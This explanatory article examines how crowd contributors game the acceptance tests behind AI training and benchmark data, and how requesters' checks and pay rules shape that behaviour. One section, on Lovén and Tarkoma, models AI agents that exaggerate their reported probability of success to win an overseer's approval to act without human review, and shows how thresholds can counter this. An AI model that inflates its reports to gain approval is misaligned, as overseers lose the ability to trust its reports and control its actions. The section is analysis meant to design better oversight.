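# How contributors game payment for accepted data in crowdsourced AI datasets

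## Who supplies AI data, how they are paid, and what counts as gaming

Crowdsourced AI datasets are collections of labels, ratings, written examples and test questions that many people produce, usually online and for money. Developers use them to train AI systems or measure how good they are. *Contributors* supply the material, and a *requester*, which can be a person or an organisation, commissions it and decides what to accept. A requester can rarely watch a contributor work, so pay tends to depend on some check of the finished product. The *acceptance test* is whatever decides whether a contribution earns money or a place in the dataset. It can be a human reviewer, a comparison with other people's answers, or an automatic filter. Gaming, roughly, means passing that test without doing the work it is meant to check.

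Who the contributors are depends on the work. Jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace for small online tasks, take seconds, while projects on freelance sites such as Upwork last days or weeks (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, 2025). A newer tier of firms recruits professionals, including laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want a side income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rates vary widely between firms. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

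### One contribution from start to finish

Requesters, who post tasks such as rating social media posts for violent intention, often guess how much to pay. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters, mostly researchers and mostly users of Mechanical Turk. Eleven multiplied their local minimum wage by the time they thought a task would take. Another eleven picked a figure that felt appropriate, or a random one. Only three mentioned timing workers in a formal pilot. If a requester underestimates the time, the hourly wage drops, and the contributor can only raise it by working faster.

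Requesters commonly filter who can work on their tasks by *approval rate*, the share of a contributor's past work that requesters accepted. One interviewee considered anything above 95% good, another required 98% and a third 99%. Some also wanted a minimum number of finished tasks, anywhere from 50 to 1,000. Even one rejection can exclude a contributor with 50 finished tasks, because it lowers their approval rate to 98%, below the 99% that one interviewee required.

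The contributor reads the posts, rates each one and submits the ratings. The requester then applies the acceptance test. The interviewees described attention checks (questions that only a careless reader should get wrong), *gold questions* (items with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary ones), comparison with the majority's answer, logs of typing and pasting, checks for patterns such as choosing option B every time, and gut feeling. If the work passes, the contributor gets the money and a slightly better record, and if it fails, the contributor loses both. Some requesters abuse this power. Rothschild and colleagues mention mass rejections of legitimate work by requesters who want more labour at no extra cost. Finally, the requester merges the ratings of each post into a single rating, often the majority's, which goes into the dataset.

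Expert work follows a similar process but involves more people. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the experience of a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, with the data company Mercor. An AI interviewer asked about her CV. She signed a contract, which also required a background check and monitoring software on her computer, and joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, and it stopped after two days. Workers in that position have little to guide them except the instructions and what reviewers accept.

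### What contributors make and what they get for it

An *honest report* is a contribution in which the contributor states what they observed or believe after doing the task as asked. A label is honest if it matches what the contributor saw in the post or picture. In a preference rating, the contributor compares chatbot answers and picks the better one, and developers train on the choices. The rating is honest if the contributor read both answers and picked the one they thought was better. A written example is honest if the contributor composed it to fit the request, using their own judgement of what a good one looks like. A test question, which goes into a benchmark for measuring models, is honest if the contributor believes that the stated answer is correct and that the question tests the skill it is meant to test.

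The simplest reward is a piece rate, which pays a fixed sum for each accepted item and nothing for a rejected one. Hourly pay can also depend on acceptance, because a firm can remove people whose review scores are poor, even though no single answer determines what they earn. Writers of test questions sometimes compete for prizes or co-authorship of the resulting paper, though much of this work is also paid by the hour. For example, a Mercor listing on AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*, offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing geophysics benchmarks. Some proposals would pay contributors according to how much their data influenced a model, but Santy and colleagues note that this influence is hard to measure.

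### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

With all of these rewards, the requester wants something hard to observe but pays for a *proxy*, a stand-in that is easier to measure. People worried about proxies long before anyone labelled data for AI.

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen seemed to be the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark now known as *Goodhart's law*, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes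 the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

The most quoted version comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than Goodhart's sentence but probably too strong, since a measure can get worse under pressure and still be worth having. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how much worse it gets depends on the gap between measure and goal. In the paper's weak form of the law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, while in the strong form it harms the goal. Harm is more likely when the gap is long-tailed, meaning that measure and goal occasionally differ greatly. If this carries over to data work, a check that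 is usually right but occasionally wildly wrong may be a more dangerous basis for payment than one that is often slightly off.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell independently reached an idea similar to Goodhart's, and Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell came first. *Campbell's law* holds that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Campbell gave the example of a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. Goodhart's remark concerned a statistical relationship, whereas the Texarkana contractors had a motive to raise the scores.

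*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management paper, puts the responsibility on whoever designs the reward. In one example, an insurer measured the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but often kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" A data reviewer can create the same lopsided incentive by querying odd-looking answers that are right and passing ordinary-looking ones that are wrong.

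Another of Kerr's examples is less convincing than it first appears. Broward County in Florida paid psychiatrists $325 for an examination if they judged a person incapacitated and $125 if they did not. Of 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993, 570 (95%) ended in a finding of incapacity. That figure doesn't show how many of those people were incapacitated, or whether families mostly started proceedings in clear cases. Much of the evidence about data work also pairs a bad incentive with a suspicious result, which is a reason to investigate but does not prove gaming.

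Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may then have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. A requester who pays for agreement and hopes for candour could be in this position, since inconsistent labels are not much use for training either.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

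*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the term "Goodhart's law" covers. Its examples involve wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism is easy to find in data labelling.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for good luck. Suppose 1,000 contributors each label correctly 90% of the time, and each answers 20 gold questions. About 122 of them will get all 20 right, because 0.9 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.12. A requester who keeps only those 122 may expect near-perfect labels but will get the same 90% accuracy as from the full group, even though no one cheated.

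*Extremal* failures come from pushing a proxy past the range in which it worked. Time on task may be a decent sign of care between, say, ten seconds and a minute per post, but a requester who keeps only the slowest submissions will collect many from people who left the page open while doing something else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

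The *causal* variant requires the requester to intervene. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that fits preference ratings well, in which longer answers might be better on average only because informative answers tend to be long. A requester who notices the correlation and tells writers to produce at least 200 words will get longer answers that contain no more information.

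In the *adversarial* variant, a second party has different aims from the requester. Sometimes the contributor has those aims from the start. For example, a contributor who wants a chatbot to favour one political party could stay in the pool by answering every recognisable gold question correctly, and slant the other answers. In other cases the reward creates the aim, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a *cobra effect*, after the (possibly legendary) story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In their simple model, the contributor's new goal is the old goal plus the requester's metric. The contributor then looks for a way to raise the metric that takes less effort than good work, such as using a stock phrase that reviewers reliably like.

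A cobra effect can also come solely from which items contributors choose to label. If the platform lets people skip posts, a contributor can protect their approval rate by skipping every puzzling one. Even if all the labels they submit are honest, the dataset still loses its *unusual cases*, the rare items and answers that reviewers are unlikely to expect.

### Gaming and the things that look like it

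A proxy can therefore fail in several ways even when every contributor is honest. *Gaming* is the narrower case in which a contributor raises their reward by satisfying the acceptance test or pay formula without giving the honest report it stands for. The contributor bases the answer on what will pass instead of on the item, but need not act with malice or break a written rule. A contributor who honestly skips items is not gaming, at least where the instructions allow skipping.

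Gaming is hard to establish from a finished dataset because other causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose contributors labeling the posts about violence could choose "threat", "no threat" or "unclear", and almost no post in the dataset is labeled "unclear". Contributors may have gamed the task by avoiding "unclear" once they learned that it rarely matches the majority. But they may instead have lacked the skill to notice that the slang in some posts has two meanings, or followed bad instructions that told them to keep "unclear" for posts in a foreign language. They may also sincerely disagree with the requester because they speak the dialect and find the posts clear. Or many contributors may have chosen "unclear", and the requester filtered those answers out after submission when taking the majority label.

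The most useful test is to change what pay depends on while keeping the items and instructions the same, ideally with contributors randomly assigned to the pay rules. The explanations imply different results for this test and for some others.

| Explanation | If only the pay rule changes | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Answers move towards whatever now earns money | Work is good on items that contributors can recognise as checks and worse elsewhere; the pattern grows after rejections |
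| Low skill | Errors mostly remain | Errors gather on hard items, appear on checked and unchecked items alike, and shrink with training |
| Obedience to bad instructions | The pattern remains | The pattern is there from the first task and moves when the requester rewrites the instructions |
| Sincere disagreement | Answers mostly remain, even when they cost money | The contributor repeats the answer weeks later and can explain it; people with similar backgrounds often share it |
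| Filtering by the requester | A fixed filter keeps removing the same kinds of answer | Unusual answers are present in the raw submissions and missing from the released data |

None of these tests fully separates the explanations. Varying the *amount* of pay is a poor test because a higher rate can attract different people and make honest people more careful, and both changes would look like a response to incentives. One explanation can also lead to another. A requester who filters out "unclear" answers and refuses to pay for them teaches contributors to stop choosing "unclear", so the absence of those answers may result from filtering one month and gaming the next.

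Requesters seldom seem to run comparisons of this sort. Those interviewed by Rothschild and colleagues worried a great deal about "bad actors" and tended to blame the worker when data disappointed them, but their checks mostly cannot show that the worker was at fault. One requester built a tool to catch pasted text, but an honest contributor may draft an answer in another window. Another used time on task to reject submissions that were far too quick, but an experienced contributor can also be quick. A worse problem is that the interviewees generally asked nothing about the people who had made the data when it looked good, and work that successfully games the acceptance test does look good. To find it, a requester would need the raw submissions, including the rejected ones, along with the instructions and pay rule in force at the time. A dataset that keeps only the majority label for each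 post has none of this.

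## Why payment for acceptance favours the expected answer

Gaming is hard to recognise in a finished dataset, but the pay rule is often a good guide to where to look. A contributor who earns money only when the requester accepts an item has to consider how likely the item is to pass and how long it will take. Both tend to favour familiar items and the answers a reviewer expects. Experiments with crowd workers support the general idea that people respond to these incentives, but there is much less evidence that the incentives lead people to misreport what they saw.

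### Pay, time and the chance of acceptance

Suppose an accepted item pays *w* dollars, the contributor thinks it will pass with probability *p*, it takes *t* minutes, and a minute of the contributor's time is worth *c* dollars. On average, the item is then worth

V = wp − ct

to the contributor. The *p* in this formula is a belief, and it may be wrong. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, argue that a model of crowd workers needs such a belief, because people on Mechanical Turk often have to guess how good their work must be to earn the payment.

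Suppose a contributor earns $1 per accepted item. A familiar item takes 2 minutes and passes review 95% of the time. At 30 items an hour, an average of 28.5 pass and the contributor earns $28.50. An unusual item takes 5 minutes, because the contributor has to reread it and check the instructions, and it passes only 70% of the time, because the reviewer finds it odd too. At 12 items an hour, an average of 8.4 pass and the contributor earns $8.40.

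The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that slowness can reduce earnings more than rejection does. Even if every unusual item passed, a contributor would earn only $12 an hour. If unusual items took 2 minutes each, the contributor would earn $21 an hour at a 70% pass rate. To make unusual items pay as well as familiar ones, the requester would have to pay about $3.39 for each one accepted.

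A contributor who is free to choose will therefore skip unusual items. If the platform doesn't allow skipping, the contributor can still save time by treating an unusual item as a familiar one. Someone rating posts for violent intention might suspect that a threatening sentence is a song lyric, but label it "threat" without looking it up. Suppose this takes 2 minutes and the label is accepted 90% of the time. In the last column of the table, time is valued at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute.

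| What the contributor does | Minutes | Chance of passing | Pay per hour | Value of one item (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a familiar item honestly | 2 | 95% | $28.50 | $0.55 |
| Answers an unusual item honestly | 5 | 70% | $8.40 | −$0.30 |
| Gives an unusual item the expected answer | 2 | 90% | $27.00 | $0.50 |

For an unusual item, the expected answer takes three minutes less than the honest one and passes more often, 90% of the time compared with 70%. Raising the rate makes the problem worse, because each additional dollar per item adds 90 cents to the value of the expected answer and only 70 cents to the value of the honest one. Higher pay could help if the expected answer passed less often than the honest one. If it passed only 50% of the time, any rate above $3 an item would make the honest answer the better choice, since the extra chance of passing would be worth more than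 the three minutes. A requester who responds to poor data by raising the piece rate is assuming that contributors are rushing. If they are instead giving the expected answer because it is more likely to pass, the raise may make the data worse.

Rejection also costs more than the lost dollar because it lowers the contributor's approval rate. If a rejection reduces future earnings by $2, the honest answer's disadvantage on an unusual item grows from 80 cents to $1.20.

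### When pay depends on agreement

Some requesters don't use a reviewer and instead pay contributors for giving the same answer as another contributor. This is cheap, and it seems fair when most people can see the right answer, but it works badly for things that many people miss.

Suppose contributors are looking for coded insults, and 10% of posts contain one. Each contributor notices the insult in half of the posts that have one, and mistakenly sees one in 2% of the rest. A contributor earns $1 for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen peer, who answers honestly.

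Out of 1,000 posts, 100 contain an insult and the contributor notices 50 of them. The contributor also sees an insult in 18 of the other 900. So 50 of the 68 sightings are correct, and a contributor who sees an insult can be 74% sure that it is there. The peer, however, will notice a real insult only half the time, and will wrongly see one 2% of the time if there is none. The chance that the peer reports an insult is therefore

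0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.02 ≈ 0.37.

A contributor earns 37 cents on average for saying "yes" and 63 cents for saying "no", so even one who thinks the insult is probably there earns more by saying "no".

When the contributor sees no coded insult, "no" matches the peer about 95% of the time. The best policy is therefore to say "no" to every post, which doesn't require reading any of them. Over 1,000 posts, honest answers match an honest peer about 915 times, and always saying "no" matches about 932 times. The gain is only $17, but it grows as other contributors do the same. If half the peers always say "no", the chance of a match for "yes" falls from 37% to about 19%. If everyone says "no", agreement rises to 100% and no coded insults are labelled. A requester who measures quality by agreement would think the labels had improved.

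Agreement payments discourage honest reports of coded insults because the insults are easy to miss as well as rare. Even if they were common, a contributor with perfect judgement could expect a peer to confirm only half of them, and would gain nothing by reporting them. If contributors noticed 80% of insults instead of 50%, honesty would pay better than denial at the original 10% frequency, because a peer would confirm a sighting about 66% of the time. Denial would then pay better only if fewer than about 4% of posts contained an insult. Agreement payments are most dangerous for things that are both rare and easy to miss, and the people most likely to notice such things, such as speakers of the dialect in which an insult is written, stand to lose the most by reporting them.

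The example assumes that contributors have some idea of these rates, which is doubtful at the start of a job. Someone who believes that everyone else sees what they see will report the insult and expect to earn the dollar. They might learn otherwise if the platform shows them which answers earned money. Kamar and Horvitz (2012) say in *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* that rewards for agreeing with a peer, or with the system's final answer, are vulnerable to strategic manipulation. They propose paying contributors according to how well their reports predict a peer's answer, which can fix the incentive problem in the example.

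### Effort moves to the part of the job that earns money

Contributors also decide how to divide their attention within a single item. A reviewer can easily see whether a written example has the right format and length, but not whether its author thought hard about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in ordinary employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Earlier economic models usually gave the worker one task, so the main drawback of stronger incentives was that they made the worker's income riskier. With two tasks, stronger incentives for one can also draw effort away from the other.

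Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a building contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor divides effort between finishing on time and these other qualities, and how burdensome the contractor finds the work depends only on the total effort. They also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive, because they don't find it unpleasant up to that point.

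Under a fixed fee, the contractor puts in a certain amount of work, doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and detail, and so follows the owner's wishes. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, only time spent on speed earns extra money, so the contractor spends all their time on speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the owner should offer no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the owner would like the job to finish sooner.

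In a milder version, a teacher teaches basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. If the test is free of error, the best reward for a little more measured work comes to

value of the extra measured work − value of the unmeasured work that it displaces.

Suppose one more accepted label is worth $1 to the requester, but hurrying to produce it makes the contributor less careful with other labels, which reduces their value by 60 cents. The requester should then pay 40 cents for that extra label. If the lost care is worth more than $1, the requester should not reward extra labels at all.

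The case for fixed pay is weaker in crowd work than in the building example. A dataset that handles unusual cases badly is usually still worth something, so the requester may sensibly accept less careful work in return for more labels. An anonymous worker who will never deal with the requester again may also do very little for a guaranteed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully. Crowdsourcing requesters also pay piece rates, but their monitoring is often much weaker.

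Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the hard-to-measure ones in another's. A requester could follow this advice by paying piece rates for familiar items and hourly wages for unusual ones. But the requester would need to know which items are unusual before anyone had labelled them.

### A report that earns approval as well as an accuracy score

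If payment for acceptance doesn't reward truth, an obvious remedy is to pay for accuracy too. For forecasts, this can be done with a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show what happens when the same report also decides whether the forecaster gets something else they want. The paper covers marketplace operators and AI agents that ask for permission to act without human review, but not people who supply data.

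In the AI case, an agent privately believes that an action will succeed with probability *p*, and reports a probability *r*. An overseer approves the action with probability q(r). Under one common proper score, the agent chooses *r* to maximise

γq(r) − β(r − p)².

The term with β is the penalty for inaccuracy, and γ is what approval is worth to the agent. If γ were zero, the best report would be *p*.

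An agent has an incentive to exaggerate wherever a slightly higher report would improve its chance of approval. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so overstating by 0.01 carries a hundredth of the penalty for overstating by 0.1. A small enough exaggeration therefore gains the agent more than it loses, however little the agent cares about approval. If the overseer uses a sharp cut-off instead of a gradual rule, the agents who exaggerate are those whose truthful reports would fall just below it. Truthful reporting is the best choice for every agent only if approval doesn't depend on the report, but then the overseer can't use the report to decide anything.

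If the chance of approval rises in a straight line with the report, everyone exaggerates by the same amount under this score, and the overseer can subtract it. But Lovén and Tarkoma prove that an overseer who wants to approve every agent above some probability and none below it will never choose a straight line, provided that approval isn't so valuable that nearly everyone would lie for it. The best rule for this overseer makes the reports untruthful.

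Exaggeration need not lead to bad decisions. Suppose the overseer wants to approve agents with *p* above 0.4, and γ/β is 0.09. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.3 to win approval, because 0.3² = 0.09. If the overseer sets the threshold for reports at 0.4, every agent above 0.1 will be approved. If the overseer raises the threshold to 0.7, an agent at 0.39 would have to overstate by 0.31 and would lose more than it gains from approval, so it reports truthfully. An agent at 0.5 needs to overstate by only 0.2, so it does and is approved. The overseer therefore approves everyone above 0.4 and no one below it, just as it would if it knew each agent's true *p*.

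The same bar works whatever the mix of good and bad agents, but it has to be set for the particular score used. With a different proper score, but the same cutoff of 0.4 and γ/β of 0.09, Lovén and Tarkoma put the bar at about 0.62. Approval can also be phased in gradually. In the example with a bar at 0.7, the chance of approval can rise from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7. If γ/β is above 0.36, however, even agents below 0.4 will claim to be certain, and no fixed bar can separate them from the suitable ones. The overseer can then keep them out only by approving claims of certainty some of the time, which would mean half the time at a γ/β of 0.72.

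Data contributors are in a similar position when one answer earns both a bonus for accuracy and a reviewer's approval. They have private beliefs, the requester usually sets the rules first, and it is reasonable to assume that many contributors will choose the answer that does best on both counts together. Several other assumptions carry over less well:

- The overseer knows γ/β. Contributors differ in how much they need the work, and a requester can't easily find out. With the bar at 0.7, a contributor whose ratio is 0.16 gets through with any belief above 0.3, while one whose ratio is 0.04 needs at least 0.5. The bar then selects for need as well as for knowledge.
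- An outcome eventually shows whether the report was accurate. Many labels have no known answer, and a requester who had one for every item wouldn't need the contributor.
- The agent reports one number, once. Contributors submit many answers, often with several parts. Lovén and Tarkoma think that repeated dealings may partly restore honesty, if the overseer can threaten to withdraw approval. On a platform with approval rates, repetition can also make things worse, since each acceptance opens up future work and so raises γ.

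Exaggeration is also slow to detect. In the model, an exaggerated report looks the same as an honest one from a more confident agent, and telling them apart takes four times as many outcomes each time the exaggeration halves.

Even if all the assumptions held, the shifted bar would fix only part of the problem for datasets. In the example, everyone with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports exactly 0.7, so nobody can recover what they thought. Lovén and Tarkoma accept this when the report is used only to make a decision and nobody else relies on it. A requester could use a shifted bar to admit contributors to a project based on their self-reported skill. But when the requester is going to train a model on the reports, good sorting doesn't make up for the distortion in them.

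### How crowd workers respond to pay and rejection

All of these models assume that people respond to pay and to the risk of rejection. Ho and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with 1,000 workers, who proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, with 20 typos inserted in each, for 50 cents each. They told some workers, chosen at random, that finding one typo would guarantee payment, and the first typo appeared before the third line. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos on average than those without it. So the risk of rejection made people work harder, even though nobody had told them what counted as acceptable.

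Extra money also led workers to find more typos. Among workers without the guarantee, those offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found caught 1.3 more on average. Giving everyone an extra $1 with no conditions had the same effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that people with more money at stake try harder to avoid rejection, which is what happens in the formula when *w* goes up. A further experiment counts against gratitude as the explanation, because it made no difference whether people learned of the extra money before or after they took the job.

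This is good evidence for acceptance pay when careful work is also the work most likely to pass. That is true of proofreading, since a typo is easy to verify once someone has pointed it out. Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that performance pay improved quality only where people who spent more time did better work. The proofreading experiment shows that people will spend extra minutes to avoid rejection, but it doesn't test whether they will also give up a correct answer that would look wrong to the reviewer.

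An older study that Ho and colleagues discuss comes a little closer. It compared fourteen incentive schemes, four of which tied pay to performance. Of those four, only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others produced results significantly different from the control group's. That suggests workers respond to the threat of punishment for disagreeing, although the performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30, and small bonuses often have no effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also has some support for the part of the job that is measured. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* reports a large experiment in which performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work.

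*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) offers better evidence that workers avoid risky jobs. It analysed comments by 391 American workers on Mechanical Turk's terms of use. Of the 1,092 comments, 437 were about rejection. Workers tended to prefer short, simple tasks with clear standards and to avoid requesters they didn't know. One called losing the pay for a 25-minute task "pretty rough". Another used a character counter and wrote 50 characters more than the minimum, to be sure of having done enough. These comments fit the formula well, but workers were describing their own habits, and a discussion of the rules on unpaid work was bound to attract complaints about rejection. The worker with the character counter may also have answered honestly.

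*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports a cleaner test that varied the reputation of employers who were free to refuse payment. Employers with good reputations attracted work at twice the rate of those with bad ones, but the quality of the work was the same. In that market, the fear of not being paid affected whether people took a job but not how well they did it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proofreading result, because Ho and colleagues announced the guarantee only after people had accepted the task, so nobody could respond to the risk by choosing a different employer. For datasets, the reputation result suggests that losing contributors or items could be a bigger problem than false answers, at least where people can easily go elsewhere.

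### A simulated crowd worker

Hedderich and Oulasvirta (2024), in *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality*, tried to explain many such findings with a single assumption. *Computational rationality* is the idea that people do what benefits them most, given the limits of what they know and can work out. The researchers built a simulated worker that learns by trial and error in a market that normally has five tasks. It chooses a task and then answers each question either diligently or negligently. A diligent answer takes longer, and its reward is

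(weight on money × payment) + (weight on interest × how interesting the task is).

A worker who answers negligently finishes quickly and earns only the money. Workers have limited time, and they have to try a task to find out how hard or interesting it is.

Without checks, the simulated worker answered nearly every question negligently and earned about 120 units of money per session. Hedderich and Oulasvirta then made 10% of the questions gold questions, banned the worker from a task after it got three of them wrong, and required a reputation of at least 0.9 out of 1. The worker now answered most questions diligently and earned 49 units. In other runs, it sometimes became negligent again just before its time ran out, when its reputation no longer mattered.

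With the gold questions but without the shared reputation score, negligence increased with the number of tasks on offer, because a worker banned from one task could move to another. Making a task more interesting attracted more work only when there were checks, because a negligent worker doesn't get to enjoy the task. Requiring a perfect reputation reduced the number of correct answers, because it excluded workers who had made honest mistakes.

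The simulation reproduced eight patterns from earlier studies of real workers, although Hedderich and Oulasvirta compared only the direction of each effect, not its size. It is weak evidence that people cheat, because the simulated worker can enjoy a task but gets nothing from being honest, so it was almost certain to be negligent when negligence was faster and carried no penalty. The simulation also covers rushing but not conformity. Its gold questions have correct answers, which diligent work is more likely to find, and the worker never faces a reviewer who prefers a wrong answer.

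### Contributors who value honesty for itself

Many real contributors do care about being honest, and this is easy to add to the formula. If giving an honest answer is worth *h* dollars to the contributor, then

V = wp − ct + h

for an honest answer, while the value of any other answer stays the same. How large *h* has to be depends on the job. In the example of the coded insults, denial pays 63 cents and honesty 37, so a contributor will report the insult if being honest is worth more than about 25 cents to them. They face this choice on only 7% of posts, and the total cost of honesty is $17 per 1,000 posts. Plenty of people would probably pay that without thinking about it. With the unusual items in the table, honesty costs 80 cents on a task that pays $1, and most of that is unpaid time. A contributor could easily be too honest to deny what they saw and still not be willing to spend three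 more minutes looking.

Raising the piece rate doesn't necessarily help honest people either. When the expected answer is more likely to pass, the cost of honesty rises with the rate, and there is no reason to think that *h* does too. Very small bonuses may even reduce *h* by making people care less about the work itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage relies on something like *h*, since it assumes that people will do some work well without a reward for it.

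Payment for acceptance can also shift labels towards the expected answer by driving out honest contributors, even if no contributor becomes less honest. Suppose one item in ten is unusual, nobody can skip, and the numbers in the table apply. A contributor who answers everything honestly takes an average of 2.3 minutes per item, earns about $24.10 an hour and has an approval rate of 92.5%. A contributor who gives unusual items the expected answer earns $28.35 an hour and has an approval rate of 94.5%. If a requester hires only people with an approval rate of at least 94%, the honest contributor will probably lose access to the work, and may leave before then for better pay elsewhere.

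## Labelling under approval ratings, gold questions and agreement checks

The honest contributor in the last example lost access to work because their approval rate was 92.5%. Many requesters also use gold questions or compare each label with other people's. All three tests catch some careless work, but contributors can learn from each one which answers are safe to give, and these aren't always the answers they believe are correct.

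### Approval ratings

Requesters mostly choose cutoffs by custom. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gathered advice from papers, tutorials, forums and Amazon's blog on the minimum number of approved tasks to require. The recommended minimums ranged from 100 to 10,000, and 5,000 or more was common. Newcomers have to build a record before they can take better tasks, and the study calls the poorly paid work this takes *qualification labour*. A pinned post on one workers' forum recommends concentrating on "approval milestones rather than $$$" for the first 1,000 tasks.

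The study's abstract estimates that qualifying takes about 2.25 months of full-time work, which is probably too high. The figure is the median from several Reddit threads, in which people reported taking anywhere from a month to a year to reach 5,000 approvals. The body of the paper assumes that they worked 20 hours a week, which comes to almost 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. The evidence on pay is firmer. An earlier analysis that the study cites found median earnings of $4.14 an hour on tasks that required a minimum number of approvals, compared with $2.54 across the platform.

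An approval counts the same whether the task took ten seconds or ten minutes, so a newcomer who wants 5,000 of them has an incentive to choose quick tasks with obvious answers. The approval rate strengthens this incentive, because a contributor at the cutoff has to make up for each rejection with further approvals, and the number needed rises steeply with the cutoff. The third column of the table uses the unusual item from the earlier example, where an honest answer passes 70% of the time.

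| Required approval rate | Approvals that make up for one rejection | Safe items that balance one unusual item | Rejections a perfect record of 100 tasks can absorb | Rejections a perfect record of 10,000 tasks can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 5 | 5 | 526 |
| 98% | 49 | 14 | 2 | 204 |
| 99% | 99 | 29 | 1 | 101 |

With a 98% cutoff, a contributor whose other work always passes can take on about one unusual item in 15 without falling below it. Time spent on the safe items is also paid, but someone who specialises in difficult posts will fall below the cutoff.

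People with long records have much less to fear. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers about labelling hate speech. One man in his sixties, with more than four years on the platform, said that experience gives a worker "a bit of power in the system" to take their own view. Newcomers don't have that freedom, even if they understand the slang better.

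The best evidence for approval cutoffs also comes from *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, which tested workers in 15 bands of experience and approval rate on two tasks with known answers. Workers rated the sentiment of short texts and marked every mention of two particular people or things in a document. Those with approval rates below 99% did poorly on both tasks, and fewer than a quarter of them did well on the marking task. The effect of the number of approved tasks was less clear, and according to the study, requesters could set the minimum at 2,500 without much loss of quality. Most bands had only 14 or 15 workers, so the exact cutoffs are uncertain.

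A high approval rate therefore seems to predict good work, at least where a known answer exists. This may be partly because people with good records drop out of tasks they might fail. Of the workers who opened the marking task, 657 returned it unfinished, which doesn't count against them, and 216 completed it. Only 30 returned the more familiar sentiment task, and 224 completed it. The groups that scored best on the marking task also returned it most often. This fits the idea that people protect their records by avoiding unfamiliar work, but pay is another explanation. Workers who reviewed the tasks reported earning about $8 to $15 an hour on the marking task and $22 to $51 on the sentiment task.

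An approval rate also depends on which requesters the contributor has worked for. One requester interviewed by Rothschild and colleagues accepted almost everything and rejected only deliberate attempts to spoil the data, so mediocre labels would earn a contributor an excellent rating. But another requester's unfair rejections could force a contributor who did better work to take very badly paid tasks to rebuild their rating.

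### Gold questions

According to Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, a good set of gold questions should be small, because experts have to write the answers, and should rarely repeat a question. The questions should also resemble the ordinary items and have objective, unambiguous answers.

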